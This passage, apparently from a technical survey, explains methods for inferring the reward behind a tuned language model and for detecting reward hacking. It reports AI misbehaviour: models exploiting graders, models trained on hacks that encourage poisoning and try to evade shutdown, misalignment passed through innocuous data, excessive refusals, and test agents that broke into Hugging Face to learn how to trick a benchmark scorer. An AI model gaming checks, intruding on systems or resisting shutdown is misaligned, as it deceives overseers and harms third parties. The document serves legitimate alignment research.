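This is potential shaping again. Over a whole reply, all the values cancel except the first and the last, so the total is correct up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The rewards inferred for individual words can still be wrong. If the developer scores only finished replies and rewards polite endings, the tuned model favours an opening word that makes a polite ending more likely, and that word has a positive log-ratio although it earned no reward.

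### Recovering a toxicity reward

Both main attempts to recover a known training reward learn a scoring rule from text instead of using the formula directly. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, one with 70 million parameters and the other with 410 million. They tuned both to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward.

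They then paired non-toxic text from the tuned model, o⁺, with toxic text from the baseline model, o⁻. The inferred reward is a weighted sum, R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b, where h(o) is a vector of the model's internal activations when it reads the text o. The learner adjusts only w and b. If x is R̂(o⁺) − R̂(o⁻), the loss for a pair is

- −x if x is positive, so that the tuned model's text gets the higher score;
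- −2x if x is negative, so that the toxic text gets the higher score.

This method is related to Abbeel and Ng's margin method, with a double penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round. The loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so it doesn't determine the scale of the reward. The main experiments used a minimum margin and raised the penalty factor to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

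In an initial toy test, the smaller model completed sentences of the form "The … is …" with an adjective. The training reward was about 0.5 for an adjective on a list of non-toxic words and −0.5 for one on a list of toxic words, plus random noise of up to 0.2 either way. Before this training, 151 of the model's 500 completions used a listed toxic adjective. Afterwards, none did, and 499 used a listed non-toxic one.

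The inferred reward classified the 500 sentences in the dataset with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Precision is the share of sentences assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of sentences in the class that are classified correctly. Since half the sentences were toxic, these figures imply an accuracy of about 80%.

Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree on every pair, was 0.40. If the comparison used the noisy training rewards, even a reward that split the classes perfectly would score only about 0.5, because about half of all pairs fall within a single class, where the rewards differ only by noise.

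The main test used 2,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues held out 500 of them. Their paper gives conflicting results.

| Result | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments identified | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Non-toxic comments identified | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy implied by these two rows | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy stated in the main text | 84.15% | 88.52% |

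The abstract's figure of up to 85% fits the 84.6% in the table. The figures in the main text, 84.15% and 88.52%, don't correspond to whole numbers of comments out of 500, so they may be averages over several runs or come from other data. The figure in an earlier abstract of *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) was 80.4%. The 85% figure for the larger model is the best supported because it matches the detailed results.

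All these figures measure agreement with people's labels, but the aim was to recover the training reward. On the held-out comments, the larger model's inferred reward agreed with the training reward 72.0% of the time. A failed reward from another run classified every comment as non-toxic and agreed with the training reward 64.2% of the time.

The reward inferred from the larger model also correctly classified 14.6% of the comments that the training reward misclassified. This makes it a better toxicity detector but a less faithful copy of the training reward. The learner probably avoided these mistakes because its examples were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so it could learn what toxic text looks like regardless of the reward used to tune the model. An auditor who didn't know that the training concerned toxicity couldn't have sorted the examples this way.

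The inferred rewards were also sensitive to wording. One comment explained how to object when someone nominates a Wikipedia page for deletion. When Joselowitz and colleagues reworded it without changing the meaning, the training reward rose from 5.21 to 5.28, while the larger model's inferred reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75.

The learner saved a reward after each of 60 training passes, and several of these rewards classified the comments about equally well. Some gave large bonuses to harmless text, while others gave large penalties to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a practitioner can pick the reward that suits a new task. The variety is less helpful to an auditor, who wants to know which reward the developer used.

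They also used the inferred rewards to tune the original models again. In a test with prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the smaller model's probability of producing some was 12.4% before tuning, 6.7% after tuning with the original reward and 6.2% after tuning with the inferred one. For the larger model, the three figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The smaller model's results are good evidence that the inferred reward can replace the original. The larger model's results are weak evidence, because the original reward had so little effect that almost any reasonable substitute would have matched it.

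The method failed when tuning had barely changed a model. In those cases, the smaller model's inferred reward identified none of the toxic comments, and the larger model's identified 18.4%. We would expect this from the log-ratio formula, since the ratio is 1 for every reply if tuning leaves the model unchanged.

### A probability distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept track of the many rewards that could explain a tuned model's behaviour. For each prompt, they took one short continuation from the tuned model (o⁺) and one from its baseline (o⁻), and treated the first as preferred. Their reward is again a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) averages the model's internal activations over the text. The probability of the preference is

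P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])),

where α is a fixed number.

Bou and colleagues' method approximates the log-ratio without using its formula. Suppose the learner sees two replies to the same prompt, a and b, one from each model, and isn't told which is which. The odds that a came from the tuned model are π(a)π₀(b) to π(b)π₀(a). The log of these odds is the log-ratio of a minus the log-ratio of b. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward, the best fit would therefore be the log-ratio, up to scale and a constant. A reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can only approximate the log-ratio as closely as those features allow.

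The learner starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight in θ. It can't compute the exact posterior, so it looks for the closest distribution in which the weights are independent and each follows a bell curve. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The experiments used several small models and two versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier in the main experiments and from a model that scores helpfulness in a second set.

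| Measure | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: tuned model's text scored above its baseline's | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Toxicity: non-toxic text scored above toxic text | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Toxicity: Cohen's d | 1.325 | 1.821 |
| Helpfulness: tuned model's text scored above its baseline's | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores of toxic and non-toxic text, divided by their standard deviation. Its values here are large, although the two groups still overlap. The accuracy of about 73% on helpfulness is harder to interpret, because even the true reward would score below 100%. The tuned model sometimes gives a less helpful reply than its baseline. Using the larger model hardly improved the accuracy, perhaps because a weighted sum of these features cannot fully capture helpfulness.

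Bou and colleagues then tuned the 1-billion-parameter baseline on the inferred reward after each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by no longer writing sentences, and one continuation was just "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, and *IR³* (2026) uses a related form of IRL to detect it. With the rewards from the second to fifth rounds, the continuations were fluent and on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true classifier.

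A reward can separate recorded text from two models reasonably well and still fail when a new model is tuned to maximise it. Tien and colleagues found the same problem with simulated robots. Tuning a new model is a stronger test than accuracy on held-out pairs because the new model produces text that neither original model would have written.

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior in later rounds, but a better estimate of the posterior's average could explain it on its own. The later posteriors were based on two to five times as many pairs as the first, and the new models were tuned only on the average of each posterior. Exact Bayesian updating would also give the same posterior whether the evidence arrived in one batch or five, so dividing it into rounds has no special benefit.

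### Why a narrow posterior can be wrong

A posterior shows which of the rewards considered fit best, assuming the likelihood is correct. It can become narrow even if all of them are wrong. Suppose a learner considers only two rewards for the commuter. Under the first she would take the river road on 60% of mornings, and under the second on 70%. She actually takes it on 50 mornings out of 100. If the learner initially gave the two rewards equal probability, it now gives the first 99.9%. More mornings at the same rate would raise that probability further, although neither reward predicts that rate.

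The same can happen with text. If the training reward depended on whether a reply was true, but the features captured only its tone, the learner would infer a reward for whichever tone happened to accompany true replies. More pairs would narrow the posterior around that tone. The likelihood can also be wrong, for instance if tuning changed the model in ways unrelated to the reward, such as making its replies shorter.

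Treating the weights as independent when approximating the posterior can also hide ambiguity, which Bou and colleagues measure by the posterior's width. Suppose polite replies in the data are always brief. The pairs then determine only the sum of the weights on politeness and brevity, so weights of 3 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 3. The exact posterior would be wide for each weight and narrow for the sum. A distribution with independent weights can't have that shape, and the closest one is narrow for both weights, so they look well determined when they aren't.

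In one comparison, the log-determinant, which measures the overall size of the posterior, fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. The reward's accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%, although it became better at classifying single texts. The log-determinant adds up the shrinkage over every weight. If there were 2,000 weights, for example, a fall of 701 would mean that each weight's standard deviation had shrunk by about 16% on average.

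The posterior is more useful for finding unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected text. The variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected text above an unaffected one 86 to 88% of the time, compared with 55 to 58% for a toxicity classifier and 50% for guessing.

They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, and took it as a sign that the uncertainty was genuine. But for a weighted sum with independent weights, the variance is

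Var[R̂(o)] = Σ_i σ_i² φ_i(o)²,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of weight i. It grows as the features move away from their average, whether or not the inferred reward is right. A high variance is therefore a good reason to distrust the reward on a strange text, but a low variance is not evidence that the reward is correct on a familiar one.

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive and that weak features can hide what the reward depends on. One way to check for this is to fit rewards with different features to the same pairs and see whether they still agree on new text.

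### What the reward predicts in new situations

An inferred reward can match the training reward perfectly and still mispredict what a model will do next. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the standard example, an agent playing a video game was rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

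In the original levels, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end explain the agent's behaviour equally well. A learner that inferred the coin reward would match the training reward but mispredict the agent once the coin had moved. If it instead inferred a reward for reaching the end, it would predict the agent correctly but not match the training reward. We can therefore use the known training reward to check how well a method recovers that reward, but not to determine which goal the agent acquired.

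The log-ratio has the same limit. On the kinds of prompt used in training, it estimates the developer's reward. The developer gave no reward on other kinds of prompt, so there the log-ratio only measures how tuning happened to change the replies. A reward inferred from 20-token continuations of web text, like the one for toxicity, is weak evidence about how the model will behave in a long conversation. Replies collected in a test may also be atypical if the model can tell it is being tested.

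Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in how trained agents choose between goals they have never had to choose between. They trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout training, while others had a second goal in a later stage. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

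An agent trained to reach a red cross could be pursuing the colour or the shape, and its behaviour in training can't show which. In the new mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents picked up the cross more readily than any other feature. After training on a second goal, agents also kept some preference for the features of the first, even when the second goal didn't share them.

In Brown and Young's explanation, each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features at different speeds. Suppose training on a red cross raises the value of "cross" four times as fast as the value of "red", and stops when the object is worth 5. Then "cross" is worth 4 and "red" is worth 1. In a new maze, the agent will choose a black cross over a red ring about 20 times as often as it chooses the ring over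 the cross, because e^(4−1) is about 20. In this simple version, training next on a blue ring changes only the values of "blue" and "ring", so the agent will still go for crosses.

The full version allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and predicts preferences from the training history alone. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. This gives an observer evidence beyond the behaviour to be explained. Someone who knew how readily such networks learn each feature could predict what the agent would choose before it ever faced the choice.

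The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. A version of the model that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so the full model may not capture the effects of order properly. Nobody has an equivalent list of features for a language model, whose goals may not be sums of separate parts.

### Whether a single reward fits a model

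A model might also not pursue any single reward. The log-ratio formula can't test this, because it gives a reward for any tuned model and its baseline, whatever the tuning method. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to models tuned only to predict the next token of example replies. It extracts a reward for each token from such a model's probabilities and uses it for further reinforcement learning. This can improve the model, but it isn't evidence that the original model was pursuing that reward.

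The claim becomes testable if the reward must be much simpler than the behaviour and still predict choices the learner hasn't seen. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the agent's choices between two objects follow the Boltzmann rule. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should pick A over C 88% of the time. An agent that picked C over A more than 12% of the time would break the rule.

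They fitted 24 scores to three-quarters of the 276 possible pairs of objects and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The agents' training did not require such consistent choices, so this result is good evidence that simple agents can acquire something like a single reward. However, these agents had trained on only one or two goals, while a language model learns from text by many people with conflicting aims.

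Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tested a model of conflicting aims that psychologists had developed for people. In each story, somebody has baked a cake, for example, and asks a friend for an opinion. The friend's true opinion is between one and five stars. The language model chooses what the friend would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The behaviour model gives each option u the probability

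P(u|s) ∝ exp(α[ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre]),

where s is the true opinion and α says how sharply the choice follows the total. U_inf is higher if the listener can work out the true opinion, and U_soc is higher if the listener would infer a good one. U_pre is higher if the speaker comes across as striking a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The three weights ω say how much each aim counts, and a further number φ gives the balance that the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

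Murthy and colleagues fitted these parameters to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On held-out choices, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The fitted parameters also changed in sensible directions. For example, the weight on information increased when the prompt asked a model to be informative.

This is some evidence that a few stable aims underlie a language model's choices, but random parameters are a weak baseline. A better test would compare this explanation with others for the same choices, including ones without goals. Murthy and colleagues accept that the aims they borrowed from human psychology might not best describe language models.

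Other results make a single fixed reward less plausible. The same instructions changed the language models' reward weights much more than people's. Models with a small budget for reasoning before they answered had a φ about 0.23 higher than models without one, meaning they projected more honesty. For Google and OpenAI, this compares different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. When prompted to make the listener feel good, the models put more weight on the impression they gave and less on conveying the true opinion.

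A single reward r(x,y) can account for a model that behaves differently when its instructions change, because the instructions are part of the prompt x and the model may value following them. But the more the reward varies from prompt to prompt, the less an auditor can infer about the reward on one set of prompts from the model's behaviour on another.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked two open models, Qwen and Llama, across eight combinations of starting model, feedback data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback emphasising harmlessness increased the weight on kindness, and feedback emphasising truthfulness increased the weight on information. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method, and the two models did not converge when trained on the same data. An auditor who fits a reward to a tuned model without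 also fitting one to the starting model may therefore be measuring mostly values the model already had before tuning.

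## A model that exploited a flawed reward, and what its imitators copy

A developer who wants a language model to write good replies may train it on scores that happen to favour long ones. The model then learns to write long replies, and a learner that accurately infers the model's reward will find a reward for length. This is the proxy reward, the one used in training. Inferring that the developer wanted quality is a different task.

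Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, a short correct one and a padded version of it. The proxy gives them 1 and 3 points, while the developer would have given them 2 and 1. If training finds the best policy and the penalty weight λ is 1, the log-ratio reward gives the padded reply 2 points more than the short one, as the proxy does. But a developer who really did prefer padding could have used the same proxy and ended up with the same model. The learner therefore can't tell which reply the developer preferred from the model's replies alone, however many it collects. To find the flaws in a proxy, an auditor also needs evidence about what its designers intended.

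### Recovering the reward used in training

In *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues infer the proxy reward by comparing a tuned model's behaviour with its baseline's, and get the evidence about intention from people. They split the inferred reward into parts that a person can read, then use known examples of reward hacking to find which parts are responsible for it.

For each prompt x, they take one reply τ⁺ from the tuned model and K replies τ₁, …, τ_K from the baseline. A neural network R scores all of them and learns to pick out the tuned model's reply. Its loss for the prompt is

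−log( exp(R(x,τ⁺)) / [exp(R(x,τ⁺)) + Σ_j exp(R(x,τ_j))] ).

With K = 4, a network that gives every reply the same score assigns each a probability of 1/5, and the loss is 1.61. If it scores the tuned model's reply at 2 and the others at 0, the probability of the right reply rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.43.

The best fit is the log-ratio reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, as with Bou and colleagues' pairs, which correspond to K = 1. The auditor only needs to sample from both models and never has to calculate the probability of a reply.

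Beigi and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using five existing reward models as training rewards. They compared each inferred reward with the real one. They also trained a new model on the inferred reward and had GPT-4 choose between its replies and those of the original tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no overall preference.

| Training reward | Spearman correlation with inferred reward | Pairs of replies ranked the same way | Win rate of new model |
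|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. The two rewards also agreed on 89 to 93% of the replies in the top tenth. This matters because further training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring replies, where hacks also tend to appear.

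These results are good, but the abstract and introduction overstate them. The correlation of 0.89 in the abstract is the highest of the five, but the introduction wrongly gives it as the minimum. The introduction also says that every win rate is within 2 points of 50%, but only three are. The abstract claims that the method identifies hacking features with a precision above 90%, a figure that appears in none of the tables.

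More data improved the inferred reward up to a point. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of replies to 0.89 with 50,000, but doubling the data from there didn't raise it further. Enlarging the network beyond about 100 million parameters didn't help either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the remaining limit is the amount of information in the difference between the two models' behaviour.

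All these figures measure agreement with the training reward, which the tests use as the ground truth. If one of the five reward models gave too much weight to length, an inferred reward with the same error would score better than one that corrected it.

### Finding the features behind a hack

The inferred reward is itself a neural network, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it rewards length. Its last step, however, is a simple weighted sum, R = w·h + b, where h is a list of the network's internal activations. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates h as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

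h ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + constant.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i, which is zero for most features, is its strength in a particular reply. Each feature adds ω_i f_i to the reward, where ω_i = w·d_i. To find out what a feature represents, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask GPT-4o to describe what the passages have in common.

Suppose a reply restates the question at length and then answers it correctly. The feature for restating has strength 2 and coefficient 0.6, so it adds 1.2 to the reward. The feature for a correct answer has strength 1 and coefficient 0.9, so it adds 0.9. This breakdown shows how much reward the model got for restating the question, but not whether the developer wanted it to do so, as they might if they were building a tutor for young children.

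To settle this, Beigi and colleagues use a set of hacked replies, which earn high proxy scores although people can see that they are bad. For each feature they compute

H_i = (average contribution in hacked replies − usual average) / usual standard deviation.

The method flags a feature as part of the hack if its index, H_i, is above 2 and its average contribution in the hacked replies is positive. If restating usually adds 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and adds 1.2 in the hacked replies, its index is 2.7 and it is flagged. If a correct answer usually adds 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and adds 0.9 in the hacked replies, its index is 0.25 and it is not flagged.

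For replies that were too long, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and lists used as padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. Used as a detector, the combined contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked reply above an ordinary one 86 to 91% of the time across three kinds of hacking, compared with 68 to 72% for the proxy reward. Simple rules made for each kind of hacking did so 58 to 79% of the time, and worked best on excessive length.

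Beigi and colleagues are right that the method found the individual features of these patterns without being told what to look for, but it was given examples labelled to show which replies were hacked. They estimate that it needs about 100 to 500 such examples. They acknowledge that collecting them takes some prior knowledge of what hacking looks like, so an auditor who has never noticed a particular hack would have no examples of it to provide.

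The formula suggests that the index can fail in two other ways. If the tuned model pads nearly everything it writes, the usual average of a feature for padding may rise as much as its average in the hacked replies, and the feature's index will be low. If most of the labelled hacks happen to be about cooking, the index may flag features for food.

Once the method has flagged the right features, a developer can retrain the model without rewarding them. The simplest approach is to use only the clean part of the reward. The approach that worked best in most tests also subtracts a multiple of the flagged part, so that hacking lowers the model's reward. In a synthetic test with a known true reward, this penalty cut the gap between the proxy and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41. Dropping the flagged features without a penalty cut it to 0.62. A common remedy, keeping the model closer to its baseline,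 cut it only to 1.42.

The gap narrowed because the true score rose from 3.52 to 4.38 and the proxy score, which is the sum of the true score and the gap, fell from about 5.4 to 4.8. In the test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The subtraction also penalises a flagged feature where it is appropriate, so a developer who penalises caveats should check that the model still gives the necessary ones.

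### A written reward as evidence of intention

People can also learn something about a designer's intention from the proxy, because the designer chose it for a reason. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as an observation about what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it. When the robot later meets lava, it drives straight in.

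Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose her reward to produce good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of. Let w* be the weights of her true reward, w̃ the weights she wrote down and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The model is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows w̃ in M̃. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with written rewards in place of actions, and β now says how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior over w* to get a posterior.

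The posterior shows which parts of the written reward the robot should trust. The penalty Alice wrote for grass is informative, because if she hates grass, a reward that sends the robot across the lawn would have been a bad choice. M̃ contains no lava, so every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour in M̃. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

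The exact posterior is hard to compute because the robot has to compare Alice's reward with every other reward she could have written and solve a planning problem for each. One approximation uses a random sample of those alternatives. Another turns the problem back into ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in M̃ under the written reward, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. The number of demonstrations, β, is larger when Alice is better at designing rewards.

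The robot also needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty. Suppose driving round the lava takes four extra steps, each of which reduces the reward by 1, and the robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises its average reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample from the posterior. If that is −10, the robot goes round, because −4 is better than −10. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one before, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

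When the robot plans for the worst case, adding the same amount to a feature at every step can change which plan looks safest, even though it changes neither the posterior nor the plan that is best on average. The robot therefore needs a reference point for measuring each candidate reward. In a preliminary comparison, the feature totals from the training environment worked best.

The main experiments used grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The task was harder when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, because the classifier had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

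Another test imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, and both identified the terrain correctly in training. In the test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot took both possible rewards into account and went to the real target, where the sensors agreed.

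*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the true reward need not be in the set from which the designer picks her proxy. Alice may have wanted something complicated but been able to write only simple rewards. The robot's hypotheses must still include something close to her true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards, and their model treats a designer's mistakes as random rather than systematic.

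This last limitation is serious for the developer whose proxy favours long replies. Suppose the developer is equally likely to want length or quality, and can write down either as the reward. If both rewards would lead to equally long and equally good replies on the training prompts, choosing length gives no evidence about which one the developer wants. The odds rightly stay even, so the developer may still want quality.

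Now suppose the two rewards lead to different behaviour in training. Training on either reward produces 1 unit of the feature it rewards and 0.5 of the other. With β = 2, a developer who wants length writes a reward for length 73% of the time, and one who wants quality does so by mistake 27% of the time. Seeing a reward for length therefore raises the probability that the developer wanted length from 50% to 73%. A lower β weakens this evidence but never reverses it.

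Inverse reward design can correct for situations that a designer didn't foresee, but it treats padding in training as evidence that the designer wanted padding. The labelled hacks in IR³ can correct this error because they show that people rejected behaviour the proxy rewarded.

### What direct imitation copies

A learner could also copy the tuned model's replies without inferring a reward. Beigi and colleagues compared this with training on the inferred reward and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the new model to favour the tuned model's replies over the baseline's without fitting a separate reward. The last column of the table gives each score as a share of the improvement from the baseline to the original tuned model.

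| Model | Score on training reward | Share of the original improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 0% |
| Trained to copy replies | 3.78 | 68% |
| Trained on inferred reward | 4.41 | 94% |
| Trained with DPO | 4.52 | 99% |
| Original tuned model | 4.55 | 100% |

The scores come from the training reward, so they measure how much of the tuned model's success on the proxy each method reproduced. If some of that success came from hacking, a method that reproduced nearly all of it probably reproduced the hacks too. DPO copies the tuned model most closely but doesn't produce a separate reward that an auditor could examine.

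A model trained on examples of hacking may learn more than the hacks. Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They built a dataset of over a thousand short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, each with a reply that exploits a weakness in how the task is graded. They used ordinary supervised training, which is behavioural cloning, to teach these replies to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen3 models.

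The trained models also exploited new kinds of grading. They preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when they could write their own reward functions, wrote ones that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to evade shutdown.

The dataset contained nothing of this sort, but its examples don't determine what a model should do in other situations. They fit both a tendency to exploit weak graders and a broader disregard for what people want. The red cross in Brown and Young's mazes left a similar ambiguity between colour and shape. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because they deliberately wrote the hacks into a dataset. A model that discovers hacks during reinforcement learning may generalise differently.

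### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

Removing the hacked replies before training a new model on the rest may not be a sufficient precaution. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can acquire its teacher's preference from data with no visible connection to that preference.

In the best-known experiment, a teacher model was told that it loved owls and then asked to continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on the replies that contained nothing but numbers in the required format. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the owl instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

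The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait, the broad misalignment that another teacher had developed after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from this teacher's lists. Students trained on what remained still gave misaligned replies to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students whose teachers were ordinary models. Teachers also passed on traits through code and written reasoning.

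The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. A small example shows how a preference could pass between models with the same starting weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for owls is a.

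1. Training raises the teacher's a to 1, so it likes owls. Its output on number tasks also rises to 1.
2. The student starts with both weights at zero and learns to match the teacher's output on number tasks.
3. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises each of them to 0.5.

The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training included no examples about animals. If that liking had depended on a third weight, matching the numbers would not have changed it.

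Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher has taken a small training step, then a small step of imitation on any inputs moves the student in a direction that agrees with the teacher's step, or at least doesn't oppose it. To first order, the agreement between the two steps is a sum of squares, which can't be negative. The theorem covers small steps and students trained on the teacher's full output, so it doesn't by itself explain an effect as large as the one with owls.

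Later in 2025, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect largely to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Most of the effect disappeared when they left those tokens out of the student's training, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. A developer who wants to reuse a suspect model's output therefore has better options than searching it for objectionable content. The most direct is to train a student from a different base model.

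### One break-in with two possible motives

Outside a laboratory, investigators may not know either the training reward or the goal that a model learned from it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the benchmark.

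The following month, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed instead to have been mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

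The break-in fits both motives. An agent looking for solutions has reason to search private files for other attempts at the benchmark, and so does an agent trying to learn how the scorer judged those attempts. Either motive would also serve the goal of getting a passing score. But the two agents should behave differently once they have the answers. An agent that only needs an answer should stop and submit it, while one trying to learn how the scorer will judge it should keep looking.

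Days before the break-in, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answer to any task in the benchmark, and they kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Many were also confident that their own task could not be solved in the intended way, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

The agents didn't simply submit the answers they had because they had concluded, from a paper about the benchmark, that the scorer would check how they obtained each answer and fail them for using a shortcut. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the test worked might conclude that they didn't care about passing. The commuter who overestimates the motorway's travel time misleads an observer in the same way.

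The investigators could identify these beliefs because they had access to the agents' written reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's poker case, in which reading a player's decision procedure would reveal things that can't be inferred from her bets alone.

They then looked more closely at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI system read the transcripts and tagged each agent with every motive it expressed.

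| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags alone barely distinguish the two explanations, because almost every agent expressed both motives. When the system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues think the distinction was often ambiguous, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. The agents already had the answers, which is therefore stronger evidence than these percentages.

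The percentages are also uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out.

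A desire to pass the test also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could benefit only the others, and they often mentioned helping their peers in their reasoning. One OpenAI researcher remarked that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for this. The investigation covered what the agents were trying to do but not how training had produced the behaviour, so the rewards that led to it remain unknown.

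## A demonstrator and a learner who influence each other

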